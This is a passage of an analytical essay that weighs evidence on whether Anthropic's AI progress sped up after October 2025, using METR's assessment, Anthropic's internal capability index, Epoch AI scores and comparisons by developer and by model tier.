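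They also tested the effect of the automatic score by hiding it in four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both multipliers fell by about half or a little more, so Claude Opus 5 remained eight to nine times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that unclear goals lower performance without slowing its growth, though two models and four tasks are weak evidence.

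Evidence from actual work gives less support for a speed-up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This record covers only four months at one company, and it may have its own composition effect. If staff hand over harder work as the models improve, the measured success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Still, the record is a reason not to read TasteVal's three-month doubling time as the pace of AI research.

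Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate is based partly on unreleased models, which none of the three public records includes, so part of the speed-up could not yet have appeared in public scores.

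## One developer's record: Anthropic's internal index

Public records pool several companies, so a speed-up at one company may not show until that company takes the lead. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, can reveal one earlier because analysts can fit its trend to Anthropic's models alone. METR estimates from this index that Anthropic has improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate is the most direct evidence for the second speed-up, but also the hardest for outsiders to check.

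### What a single developer's series leaves open

In the regression with developer terms, each developer has its own level, slope and change in slope. A series from one developer has only one of each, so neither a change in the mix of companies nor one company overtaking another can bend it. A company can also test all its models the same way, whereas a public index has to combine results from different testers.

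The mix of tiers can still change, and a shift towards large models, such as the Mythos tier Anthropic added in 2026, would make the line steeper.

Anthropic's release decisions also affect the record. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff could first use an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the card. On a trend of 15 points a year, dating the model by internal use instead of publication puts it 1.7 points further above the trend. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so a record of generally available models would omit it.

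A single developer also has few models. Suppose eight models come out at regular intervals over 19 months, scatter around their trend by 2 points, and have a fitted slope of 13.6 points a year. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 10.3 to 16.9. Even if the later slope were known to be exactly 28.8, its ratio to the earlier slope could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.8.

### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

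The AECI uses Epoch AI's approach with Anthropic's own benchmarks added. The two indices are easy to confuse, and Anthropic changed its wording to distinguish them the day after publishing the Mythos Preview card. Internal benchmarks can help measure the most capable models, for which public benchmarks become too easy, but a company may also tune its models to them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, suggests that such tuning could inflate Anthropic's scores relative to Epoch AI's. Tuning would steepen the slope only if it increased over time, because a constant amount would raise all the scores equally.

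In the card, Anthropic calculated the slope ratio several times, breaking the trend at a different model each time. A break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. This is the lowest ratio, and the highest is 4.3.

Every choice gives a ratio well above 1, but all the ratios depend on Mythos Preview, the last model in the series. In a follow-up, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year through eight models. By the end-point formula, an excess of that size gives a ratio of about 2.2 over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5 and 4.2 over seven weeks. One strong model could therefore produce nearly the whole range of ratios.

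The follow-up also covered Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the tier below, which was only 1.0 point above the same trend. If Anthropic's growth had risen to 1.9 times 13.6 points a year in October 2025, a model released six months later should have been about 6 points above the old trend. Of the two models, only Mythos Preview was that far above it. Some of the eight models in the trend may have come out after the break, which would hide part of a speed-up, but a trend of only 13.6 points a year suggests that this effect was small. In April 2026, a one-time gain from a larger tier explained the scores at least as well as faster progress across the company.

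*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* favours a similar explanation. It cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus, and argues that the jump may have been temporary. Progress would then slow as later models' training compute returned to trend. The post could not establish how much compute Anthropic had used. Its guess of about 10²⁷ operations would put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though possibly above Anthropic's own.

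Anthropic wrote in the card that it could attribute the jump to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The ratio in later system cards

The later estimates are lower than most of the April range, but they have not fallen back to 1:

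| Source | Published in 2026 | Slope ratio or speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card | April | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break model |
| Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | By early November | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | November | 1.9 |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz, who cites the Opus 5.5 card for a speed-up of 1.5 or more. Because 1.5 is a lower limit, the step from 1.5 to 1.7 does not show that progress accelerated in the weeks between the two cards. The four estimates also share most of their models, so they are updates of one measurement rather than independent measurements.

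Some decline after April was to be expected, because the excess of a single strong model matters less as the period after the break gets longer. Suppose Anthropic had released models at regular intervals and their scores had followed the old trend of 13.6 points a year, apart from a permanent jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. By October 2026, a joined line with a break in October 2025 would have a slope ratio of about 1.5. The latest estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are higher, which favours a change in slope, but only slightly, because there are so few models.

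### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. According to their summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data included AECI scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute in different areas, staff numbers and records of who had contributed to progress. METR also saw internal surveys, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI systems had done on their own, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

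METR initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a company would probably have to expand its other inputs remarkably fast to double its overall pace. The finding went against this expectation, which is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers relied on Anthropic for the data and some of the analysis. Two Anthropic researchers met with them frequently, collected data and commented on the work.

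Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

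### The estimate of 1.9 and its range

METR gives two ranges for the speed-up. The first, a statistical estimate from the AECI, is a slope ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old pace was 15.5 points a year, the new one is between about 23 and 43. The second is a judgement based on all the evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team and quotes a plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

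The shape of the record supports October 2025 as the break date. The podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), says the chart's line suddenly gets about twice as steep around that month. The date is also a cautious choice among those Anthropic had already published, because it falls just before the release of Opus 4.5, the break model that gave the lowest ratio in Anthropic's April card.

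The break date was chosen from the bend in the scores, so it has the usual problems of a searched date. The April card partly solves them because Anthropic had already used Opus 4.5 as a possible break model, which makes later models a fairer test of a break in late 2025. The estimated ratio stayed well above 1 when those models were added.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. The lowest estimate is close to no speed-up. The choice of method therefore matters about as much as the statistical noise within METR's main estimate, and the 95% interval alone understates the uncertainty.

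Lorica also reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A speed-up at Anthropic alone could produce this drop. If half the models in a trend came from a company whose growth rose 1.9-fold, and the other half from companies that had been growing equally fast and did not speed up, the pooled ratio would be 1.45. The possible second break in the public ECI is of a similar size. The lower figure would be more worrying if including the other companies' models changed the scale on which METR measured Anthropic's models, because part of the 1.9 would then come from the index.

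### Easy tasks and a slow baseline

Like the public index, the AECI mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so overall progress may have sped up less than the scores suggest. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low baseline would exaggerate the ratio even if METR has measured the current pace correctly. For example, a pace of 28.8 points a year is 1.86 times an old pace of 15.5. If Anthropic would normally have improved by 20 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.44. Anthropic may have started slowly because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024).

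A longer record would help show what is normal for the company. METR's data include one unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. But the slope from that period would depend heavily on that one model, and few of today's benchmarks are easy enough to measure it well. What counts as normal also matters for Anthropic's policy threshold, because if progress was slow from 2023 to 2025, those years are the wrong baseline for judging whether it has doubled.

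Other problems could make METR's estimate too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have risen again recently, so a single slope since October 2025 would average a slower early period with a faster later one. METR also found that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. These problems would at least partly offset any bias from easy tasks, but the public evidence does not show which effect is larger.

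### What the unreleased models add

METR had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. They are better than any model the public has seen. According to Infobae, METR says these newer models explain the difference between its ratio of 1.9 and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

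Anyone measuring how fast research is moving inside the company needs to include its unreleased models, because a record of released models alone partly reflects commercial decisions. The unreleased models also add data after Mythos Preview, the period most informative about whether the slope changed.

However, they add less information than three entirely new models would. The forum user dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. He thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the two scores in a pair share most of their errors, and a fit that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval.

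An analyst who dates public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training will make the latest part of the trend line too steep, because training ends before release. Suppose growth since the break appears to be 1.9 times the old rate, and that estimate depends on one unreleased model that finished training 12 months after the break. If Anthropic would have released the model six weeks after training ended, dating it by release would lower the ratio to about 1.7. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids the problem.

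### Why METR rejects a jump alone

A single jump at Mythos fits the public models. If that is what happened, Anthropic's models should again gain about 15.5 points a year after the jump, or 8 points between April and October 2026. At 28.8 points a year, they would gain 14. The difference of more than 6 points is larger than the likely error in one score.

The unreleased models instead continue along the steeper line, so Mowshowitz rejects the jump-only reading. The overall ratio is weaker evidence against that reading, because a jump alone would by now produce a ratio of about 1.5, which is the lower end of METR's interval. The path of the models after Mythos Preview can rule out a jump alone, although only a few models define that path and some of them are closely related.

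The evidence counts against a jump alone, but a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller change in slope also fits, as dprkay found by redrawing METR's chart. The company would still have sped up in that case, but a forecaster who extended the full 1.9-fold pace would count part of a one-time gain as permanent growth.

### Compute and the pace of progress

A bend in the AECI shows that something changed, but not what caused it. METR therefore compared the bend with data on Anthropic's inputs, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

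Anthropic does use more training compute every year. Growth at a steady rate contributes to the slope both before and after the break, so it cannot explain why the slope changed. A simple equation makes this clearer:

$$\text{slope} = k\,g + a$$

Here g is the number of times training compute doubles in a year, k is the number of points each doubling adds, and a is the yearly gain from everything else, such as better algorithms and data. If g stays the same across the break, the whole change in slope must come from k or a. METR's finding about g is therefore strong evidence against the most obvious explanation, provided each doubling of compute still adds about as many points as before.

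Steady scaling on average does not fully settle what happened at Mythos Preview. A company can train one model with more compute than its trend implies and then keep scaling at the usual rate. The AECI would then jump and continue to grow at its old pace. Compute could therefore account for some of the jump without accounting for the change in slope.

### How much of the speed-up AI assistance explains

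METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not 80% of the progress itself. If growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, AI would account for 10.6 points of the 13.3-point increase and other causes for 2.7. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would then be improving by about 18 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast as before.

The calculation assumes that the effects of the causes add together. They could instead multiply, for example if faster coding makes each new employee more productive. Dividing a 1.9-fold speed-up in the same proportions would then give a factor of 1.67 for AI and 1.14 for everything else. AI is the main cause in both versions, but its effect alone is well short of a doubling.

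METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not caused the gains in Mythos Preview. But if the 80% figure is roughly right, those other causes must have weakened as AI assistance grew. Suppose AI accounted for 40% of the extra 13.3 points at first, so that other causes contributed 8. If those causes still contributed 8 points a year but now made up only 20% of the acceleration, the total increase would be 40 points and the slope ratio would be 3.6, which is higher than METR considers likely.

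As Rodriguez describes the argument, a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they can explain why it has lasted. The argument is less convincing for hiring than for the other two causes. A breakthrough or a new dataset may give a one-time gain, but new employees keep working, so a larger staff could keep progress faster for years.

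METR could check this explanation because it saw Anthropic's staff numbers, but readers of the public version cannot. The remaining quotations show some disagreement inside the company. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but the company redacted that explanation.

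The public version also omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The published evidence includes informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

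A twelvefold productivity gain could fit with a doubling of the company's pace. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half into training runs and experiments that take as long as before. The whole process then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is 1.85 times as fast. With a sixfold gain, it would be 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the reported productivity gain barely changes the company's pace in this example, so the polls are compatible with METR's estimate but do little to confirm it.

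In interviews, employees told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research on its own, although there were signs that such independent work would soon matter more. METR saw no clear limit in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that assessment because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the review.

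### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied on the day METR published. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic had made them because details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

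He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The analysis could help if it contains the AECI scores with consistent dates and tiers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's previous account, its August risk report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

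In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it relied partly on models it expected to build, so the determination is not a second measurement of the slope ratio. The policy does not require an exact share to be attributed to AI, so the 80% matters less than whether the pace has doubled. METR's interval for the change in pace runs from well below a factor of 2 to well above it.

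## Splitting the record by developer and by model tier

In November 2026, the forum user nostalgebraist argued that the frontier's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 may be the same kind of event at two companies. On this account, the 2024 break was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each developer may therefore have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reasoning training. If so, the two breaks don't mean that progress keeps accelerating.

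### Why reasoning training could give a temporary speed-up

A developer first pretrains a model on a huge body of text, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. At first, reinforcement learning used little computing power, so developers could increase that amount enormously at low cost. Epoch AI put o3's reinforcement learning at about 10% of its pretraining compute. A slide that xAI showed three months later, at the launch of Grok 4, implied 100% for that model.

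Suppose a developer raises its reinforcement learning compute from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%. Its total training compute grows by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, to 100%, raises the total by 82%, and the one after that would multiply it by 5.5. If each tenfold increase improves the model by a similar amount, progress is fast while the increases add little to total compute, then slows as they add more. A developer that starts scaling reinforcement learning later goes through the same fast period later.

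A rise in the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's speed-up. METR found that faster growth in total training compute did not cause it, but the share spent on reinforcement learning could have risen while the total grew at its usual rate. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast period will end, with a best guess of 2026 or 2027.

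A commenter on another forum post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, estimates that Anthropic took a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots and Google more than two years. The commenter therefore expects developers to need until 2026 or 2027 to do reasoning training well. But Google passed o1's score on the ECI after only three and a half months, and Anthropic after five. Any longer delay would have to be in something less visible than a first competitive reasoning model.

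### Developer slopes in the public scores

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores are good enough for a rough check of the 2024 claim. Each slope below is the score gain between two models from the same developer, divided by the time between them.

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.2 | 7.7 |
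| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L (May 2023) to Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 12.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 17.1 | 1.4 |

The pattern is the one nostalgebraist describes. OpenAI's models barely improved for 14 months and then improved very quickly, while the other two companies' trends changed much less. (GPT-4 scores 126.2 in this edition of the index. Taking its score of 125.8 from the December 2025 edition, but GPT-4o's 128.8 from this one, would give OpenAI an early pace of 2.6 points a year.)

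The ratio of 7.7 is not a good estimate of how much OpenAI sped up, though. Other reasonable end points change it a great deal:

| Change to OpenAI's comparison | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 17.2 | 7.7 |
| Start from GPT-4's June 2023 version | 7.5 | 17.2 | 2.3 |
| Break at o1-mini (September 2024) instead of GPT-4o | 7.0 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
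| Start from GPT-3.5 (March 2022), December edition | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9 |
| Start from InstructGPT (January 2022), December edition | 10.4 | 17.5 | 1.7 |

OpenAI's trend steepens in every row, but the ratio of its later pace to its earlier pace ranges from 1.7 to 7.7. Most of the uncertainty is in the earlier pace. Anthropic's ratio also depends on where the record starts. It is 1.3 starting from Claude Instant (August 2023) and 0.7 starting from Claude 2.1 (November 2023), which scored lower than either of its predecessors. Anthropic's range is still entirely below OpenAI's.

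Measurement error makes the contrast less certain. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 3 points a year for each company's earlier slope. OpenAI's earlier slope is 9 points a year lower than Anthropic's, which is about two standard errors of the difference if the errors in the two slopes are independent.

A joined line gives a similar answer for Anthropic. The fit uses the nine models up to Sonnet 4.5 that each set a company record, and fixes the break at 8 April 2024, Epoch AI's date for the frontier break. The slope rises from 10.7 points a year before the break to 13.3 after it, with a 95% interval for the change of about −3 to 8 points a year. Anthropic's scores are therefore consistent with no speed-up in 2024, but also with one as large as the frontier's 7 points a year.

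Google's record is the least reliable because the largest model of the first Gemini generation is missing. Starting from the mid-sized Gemini 1.0 Pro raises the earlier slope to 24 points a year and turns the speed-up into a slowdown.

The December 2025 edition also seems to have dated the stronger version of Gemini 1.5 Pro four months too early. It lists a score of 132.3 for a version from 24 May 2024, while the September 2026 edition lists two versions, one from May with 127.2 and one from late September with 132.7. Epoch AI fitted its April 2024 break to a frontier that included the 132.3 score, the highest before the first reasoning models. Correcting the date should move the fitted break later, towards September.

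### The frontier without OpenAI

Leaving out OpenAI's models shows more directly how much the 2024 break depends on them. The best score from all other developers rose by 11.0 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and by 15.4 points a year from then until Gemini 3 Pro, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the first period starts two months earlier, with PaLM 2-L, its rate is 15.0 points a year, so the pace is almost unchanged after February 2024.

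OpenAI therefore accounts for much of the bend in the record since 2023, but other developers may also have sped up. In July 2023, Claude 2 was nearly 7 points behind GPT-4, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. If Anthropic and Google were catching up in 2023 and improving faster for other reasons in 2025, their slopes would look steady even though the reasons for their progress had changed.

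OpenAI's slow year may also be partly a tier effect. The company charged much less for GPT-4o than for the original GPT-4, which suggests it was using better methods to make models cheaper as well as more capable. A series of the company's best scores doesn't measure the progress on cost. When OpenAI later put more computing power into each model and each answer, its scores would have risen faster even if its methods were improving at the same rate as before.

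METR's time horizons also show OpenAI speeding up, but they can't be used to test the claim about Anthropic. On the old tasks, OpenAI's horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, or about 0.5 doublings a year. From o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), it doubled 2.4 times a year. The earliest Anthropic model in Epoch AI's copy of the data is Claude 3 Opus, so there is no earlier trend to compare. From Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's horizon doubled 2.7 times a year. That is slightly faster than OpenAI's pace after its break, so on this measure Anthropic was not a slow developer that had yet to speed up.

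### What happened when each company adopted reasoning training

If reasoning training raises a developer's growth rate, the developer's trend should steepen soon after its first strong reasoning model. The next table shows the results of this test for four developers. The initial rise is the gap between the first strong reasoning model and the developer's best earlier model without reasoning training.

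| Developer | First strong reasoning model | Points a year before | Initial rise in points | Points a year after, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 13.3 |

All four scores rose by 7 to 9 points, and some of that was ordinary progress. Anthropic's two models were four months apart, so about half of its rise would have happened anyway at its earlier pace. DeepSeek offers the clearest comparison because it built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra training added only 18% to the total compute.

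Only OpenAI's models clearly improved faster after reasoning training arrived. DeepSeek's progress slowed, while Anthropic's and Google's continued at about the same pace. For these three companies, the effect of reasoning training looks more like a jump in level than a change in slope.

xAI offers a check on training at a larger scale. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and up to ten times as much reinforcement learning. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points higher. Over the next 13 months, up to Grok 4.6, xAI's best score rose by only 8.5 points a year. A single company may have had other troubles, but this is not what a lasting speed-up from large-scale reasoning training would look like.

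Progress also sped up among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. GPT-4.1, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 8.7 points higher. That pace of 9.5 points a year is over four times OpenAI's pace between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on its reasoning models' output, but better pretraining would explain the score just as well.

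These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a company's progress speeds up when it first releases a reasoning model. They count less against nostalgebraist's version, which depends on when the company scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic could have released a reasoning model in February 2025 and only scaled up this training later that year. But outsiders don't know when that happened, and if they infer the date from the bend in Anthropic's scores, the explanation will fit any bend. Records of how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning would settle this. METR saw Anthropic's training compute in different areas, but the public report does not give those figures.

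### Anthropic and OpenAI since October 2025

The other half of the argument concerns late 2025. The table below shows the results of fitting a joined line to the models that set a company record, with the break fixed at 1 October 2025. OpenAI's series starts with o1-mini so that its earlier break does not affect the fit.

| Series | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | F | 5% threshold |
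|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 models | 12.5 | 19.0 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic without Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 | 16.8 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI, 10 models | 12.5 | 17.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Anthropic's public models show a speed-up, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9. The thresholds are too lenient because they assume a date chosen in advance, and METR's date came from internal scores for many of the same models. The result also depends on Claude Fable 5, the last model in the series. Without it, F falls just below the threshold.

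OpenAI's trend steepened by nearly as much as Anthropic's, from the same earlier pace. Anthropic's pace rose by 6.5 points a year and OpenAI's by 4.7, with standard errors of about 2 and 3, so we can't conclude from the scores that only Anthropic sped up, or that OpenAI sped up at all. OpenAI's series ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored slightly lower.

A second speed-up at OpenAI would contradict the idea that each developer speeds up once. Anthropic's scores may also be above its old trend partly because it was catching up with OpenAI. In early October 2025 its best model was 3 points behind OpenAI's, and in June 2026 Fable 5 was almost 1 point ahead.

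Google's scores show no speed-up in this period. Its best score rose by 5.5 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was released in August 2026. This is partly because the comparison runs from a Pro model to a smaller Flash model, as Epoch AI lists no Pro model after February. But progress also slowed among the Flash models, which gained about 8 points a year between December 2025 and August 2026, down from 19 a year between May 2024 and December 2025.

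### Anthropic's tiers in the public scores

Some of the bend in Anthropic's trend could come from a change of model tier. In all the comparisons below, the data start in February 2024, when Anthropic released the first Opus and Sonnet models, and the break is set at the last model in each series before October 2025.

| Series | Points a year before | Last model | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
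|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Claude model of any tier | 12.9 | Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.5 | 1.7 |
| Opus only | 12.5 | Opus 5, July 2026 | 17.7 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet only | 17.1 | Sonnet 5, June 2026 | 11.9 | 0.7 |

The speed-up is largest when the tier can change, smaller within Opus and absent within Sonnet. Sonnet's earlier slope is steep partly because its first model scored only 119.8, but starting the series four months later, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gives a ratio of 0.9. Epoch AI lists only one Haiku model after the break, Haiku 4.5, and it came out too early (mid-October 2025) to show how fast the smallest tier improved in this period.

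The gap between tiers has changed over time, although a regression with tier effects normally assumes it is constant. Claude 3 Opus scored 6.7 points above Claude 3 Sonnet. The gap was 0.7 points for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, 2.8 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 5.7 for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Since May 2025, Anthropic seems to have improved its larger models faster than its mid-sized ones. A forecaster interested in the best Claude model should count this as faster progress. It is weaker evidence that research sped up across the company, because better methods should also help mid-sized models.

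Fable 5 belongs to a new tier, so its 4.8-point lead over Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier, doesn't measure 12 days of progress. The new tier had a real advantage, but Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 in six weeks.

### dprkay's redrawn charts

The forum user dprkay split METR's record in a similar way. METR's chart uses the AECI and includes the unreleased models, which the public index lacks. With help from Claude Opus 5.5, dprkay redrew the chart several times. One version has no trend lines. Others show only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest tier at each date (Opus, then Mythos). He also drew his own trend lines without the Sonnet models.

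He first suspected a large jump at Mythos and a moderate speed-up afterwards, as Anthropic's staff started to use the model. One fit with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the chart well. If the earlier slope was 15.5 points a year, the new one would be about 25, while METR's ratio of 1.9 would give 29. Over two years, the two estimates would differ by about 8 points.

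If Mythos started the speed-up, the slope should change some time after Mythos, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the models they improve with its help need time to train. dprkay therefore thinks a fit whose slope changes at Mythos itself makes sense only if Opus 4.5 started the speed-up. When he delayed the change in slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio rose only slightly, to 1.69.

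When Mythos models are left out, the remaining models, mostly Opus, have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two rates cannot both continue for long. Opus 4.7 was about 5 points behind Mythos Preview in April 2026, a gap that Opus would close in eight or nine months at these rates, so either the Opus line will flatten or the Mythos line will steepen. dprkay suggests that Anthropic is using Mythos models to train Opus models, a method known as distillation. This would let the smaller tier catch up quickly, then limit it to the larger tier's pace. He considers this only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 and the unreleased Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

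The steep Opus slope differs from the public scores, in which Opus gained under 18 points a year. The indices use different scales, but the difference is probably mainly due to their dates. Epoch AI's record ends in August, before Opus 5.5, while METR's runs into October. This agrees with dprkay's current hypothesis that Anthropic was improving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

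These are all informal fits to a handful of points, and dprkay publishes no intervals for them. He also drew several charts before settling on an interpretation, which makes a chance match more likely. The recent part of every line has even less support than it seems, because two of the unreleased models may share a pretrained base with public ones. He warns that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

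### What each explanation predicts

At least four explanations fit some of the record. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training late, moved to a larger tier, or sped up its research with AI, as METR believes. The apparent break may also be chance. They disagree about which models should improve next:

| Explanation | Anthropic's largest models | Anthropic's smaller models | OpenAI's models | Google's models |
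|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed reasoning training | Slow to OpenAI's pace | Slow at about the same time | Stay at the pace since 2024, then slow | Speed up once, unless Google has already scaled up |
| Larger tier | Return to the old slope after the jump | Stay on the old slope, apart from brief gains through distillation | Jump if OpenAI adds a larger tier | Jump if Google adds a larger tier |
| AI assistance in research | Keep the new pace or speed up again | Speed up by a similar factor | Speed up if OpenAI uses its models as much | Speed up if Google uses its models as much |
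| Chance | Fall back to the old trend line | Stay on their old trend line | No change | No change |

By rough extrapolation, Anthropic's best public score in June 2027 would be about 168 ECI points if the recent scores were luck and the old trend continued, 175 if there was a jump at Fable 5 followed by the old slope, 178 if growth slowed to OpenAI's average pace since o1-mini, and 181 if growth kept its pace since October 2025. A single recent score has a 90% interval about 6 points wide, so another year of data on this score alone would probably distinguish luck from continued fast growth, but not explanations with adjacent forecasts.

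Comparing tiers should give an answer sooner. If AI assistance speeds up research in general, Sonnet and Haiku should benefit along with the largest models. So far Sonnet has not, which points to the larger tier or a decision to concentrate on big models as the explanation. Haiku 5.5, which came out after Epoch AI's September table, is a useful test. The Haiku tier gained almost exactly 16 points a year from Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku, and again from 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5. At that pace, Haiku 5.5 should score about 160. If the tier has improved 1.5 times as fast since Haiku 4.5, it should score about 168. A high score could still come from distillation, so it would be stronger evidence against chance than against the larger tier as the explanation.

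If late reasoning training explains Anthropic's break, its models' scores should have started rising faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much less so on other tasks. AI assistance could also improve pretraining and data, which would raise scores on a wider range of tasks. The two patterns would differ only in degree, because researchers using AI also make the fastest progress where they can measure it.

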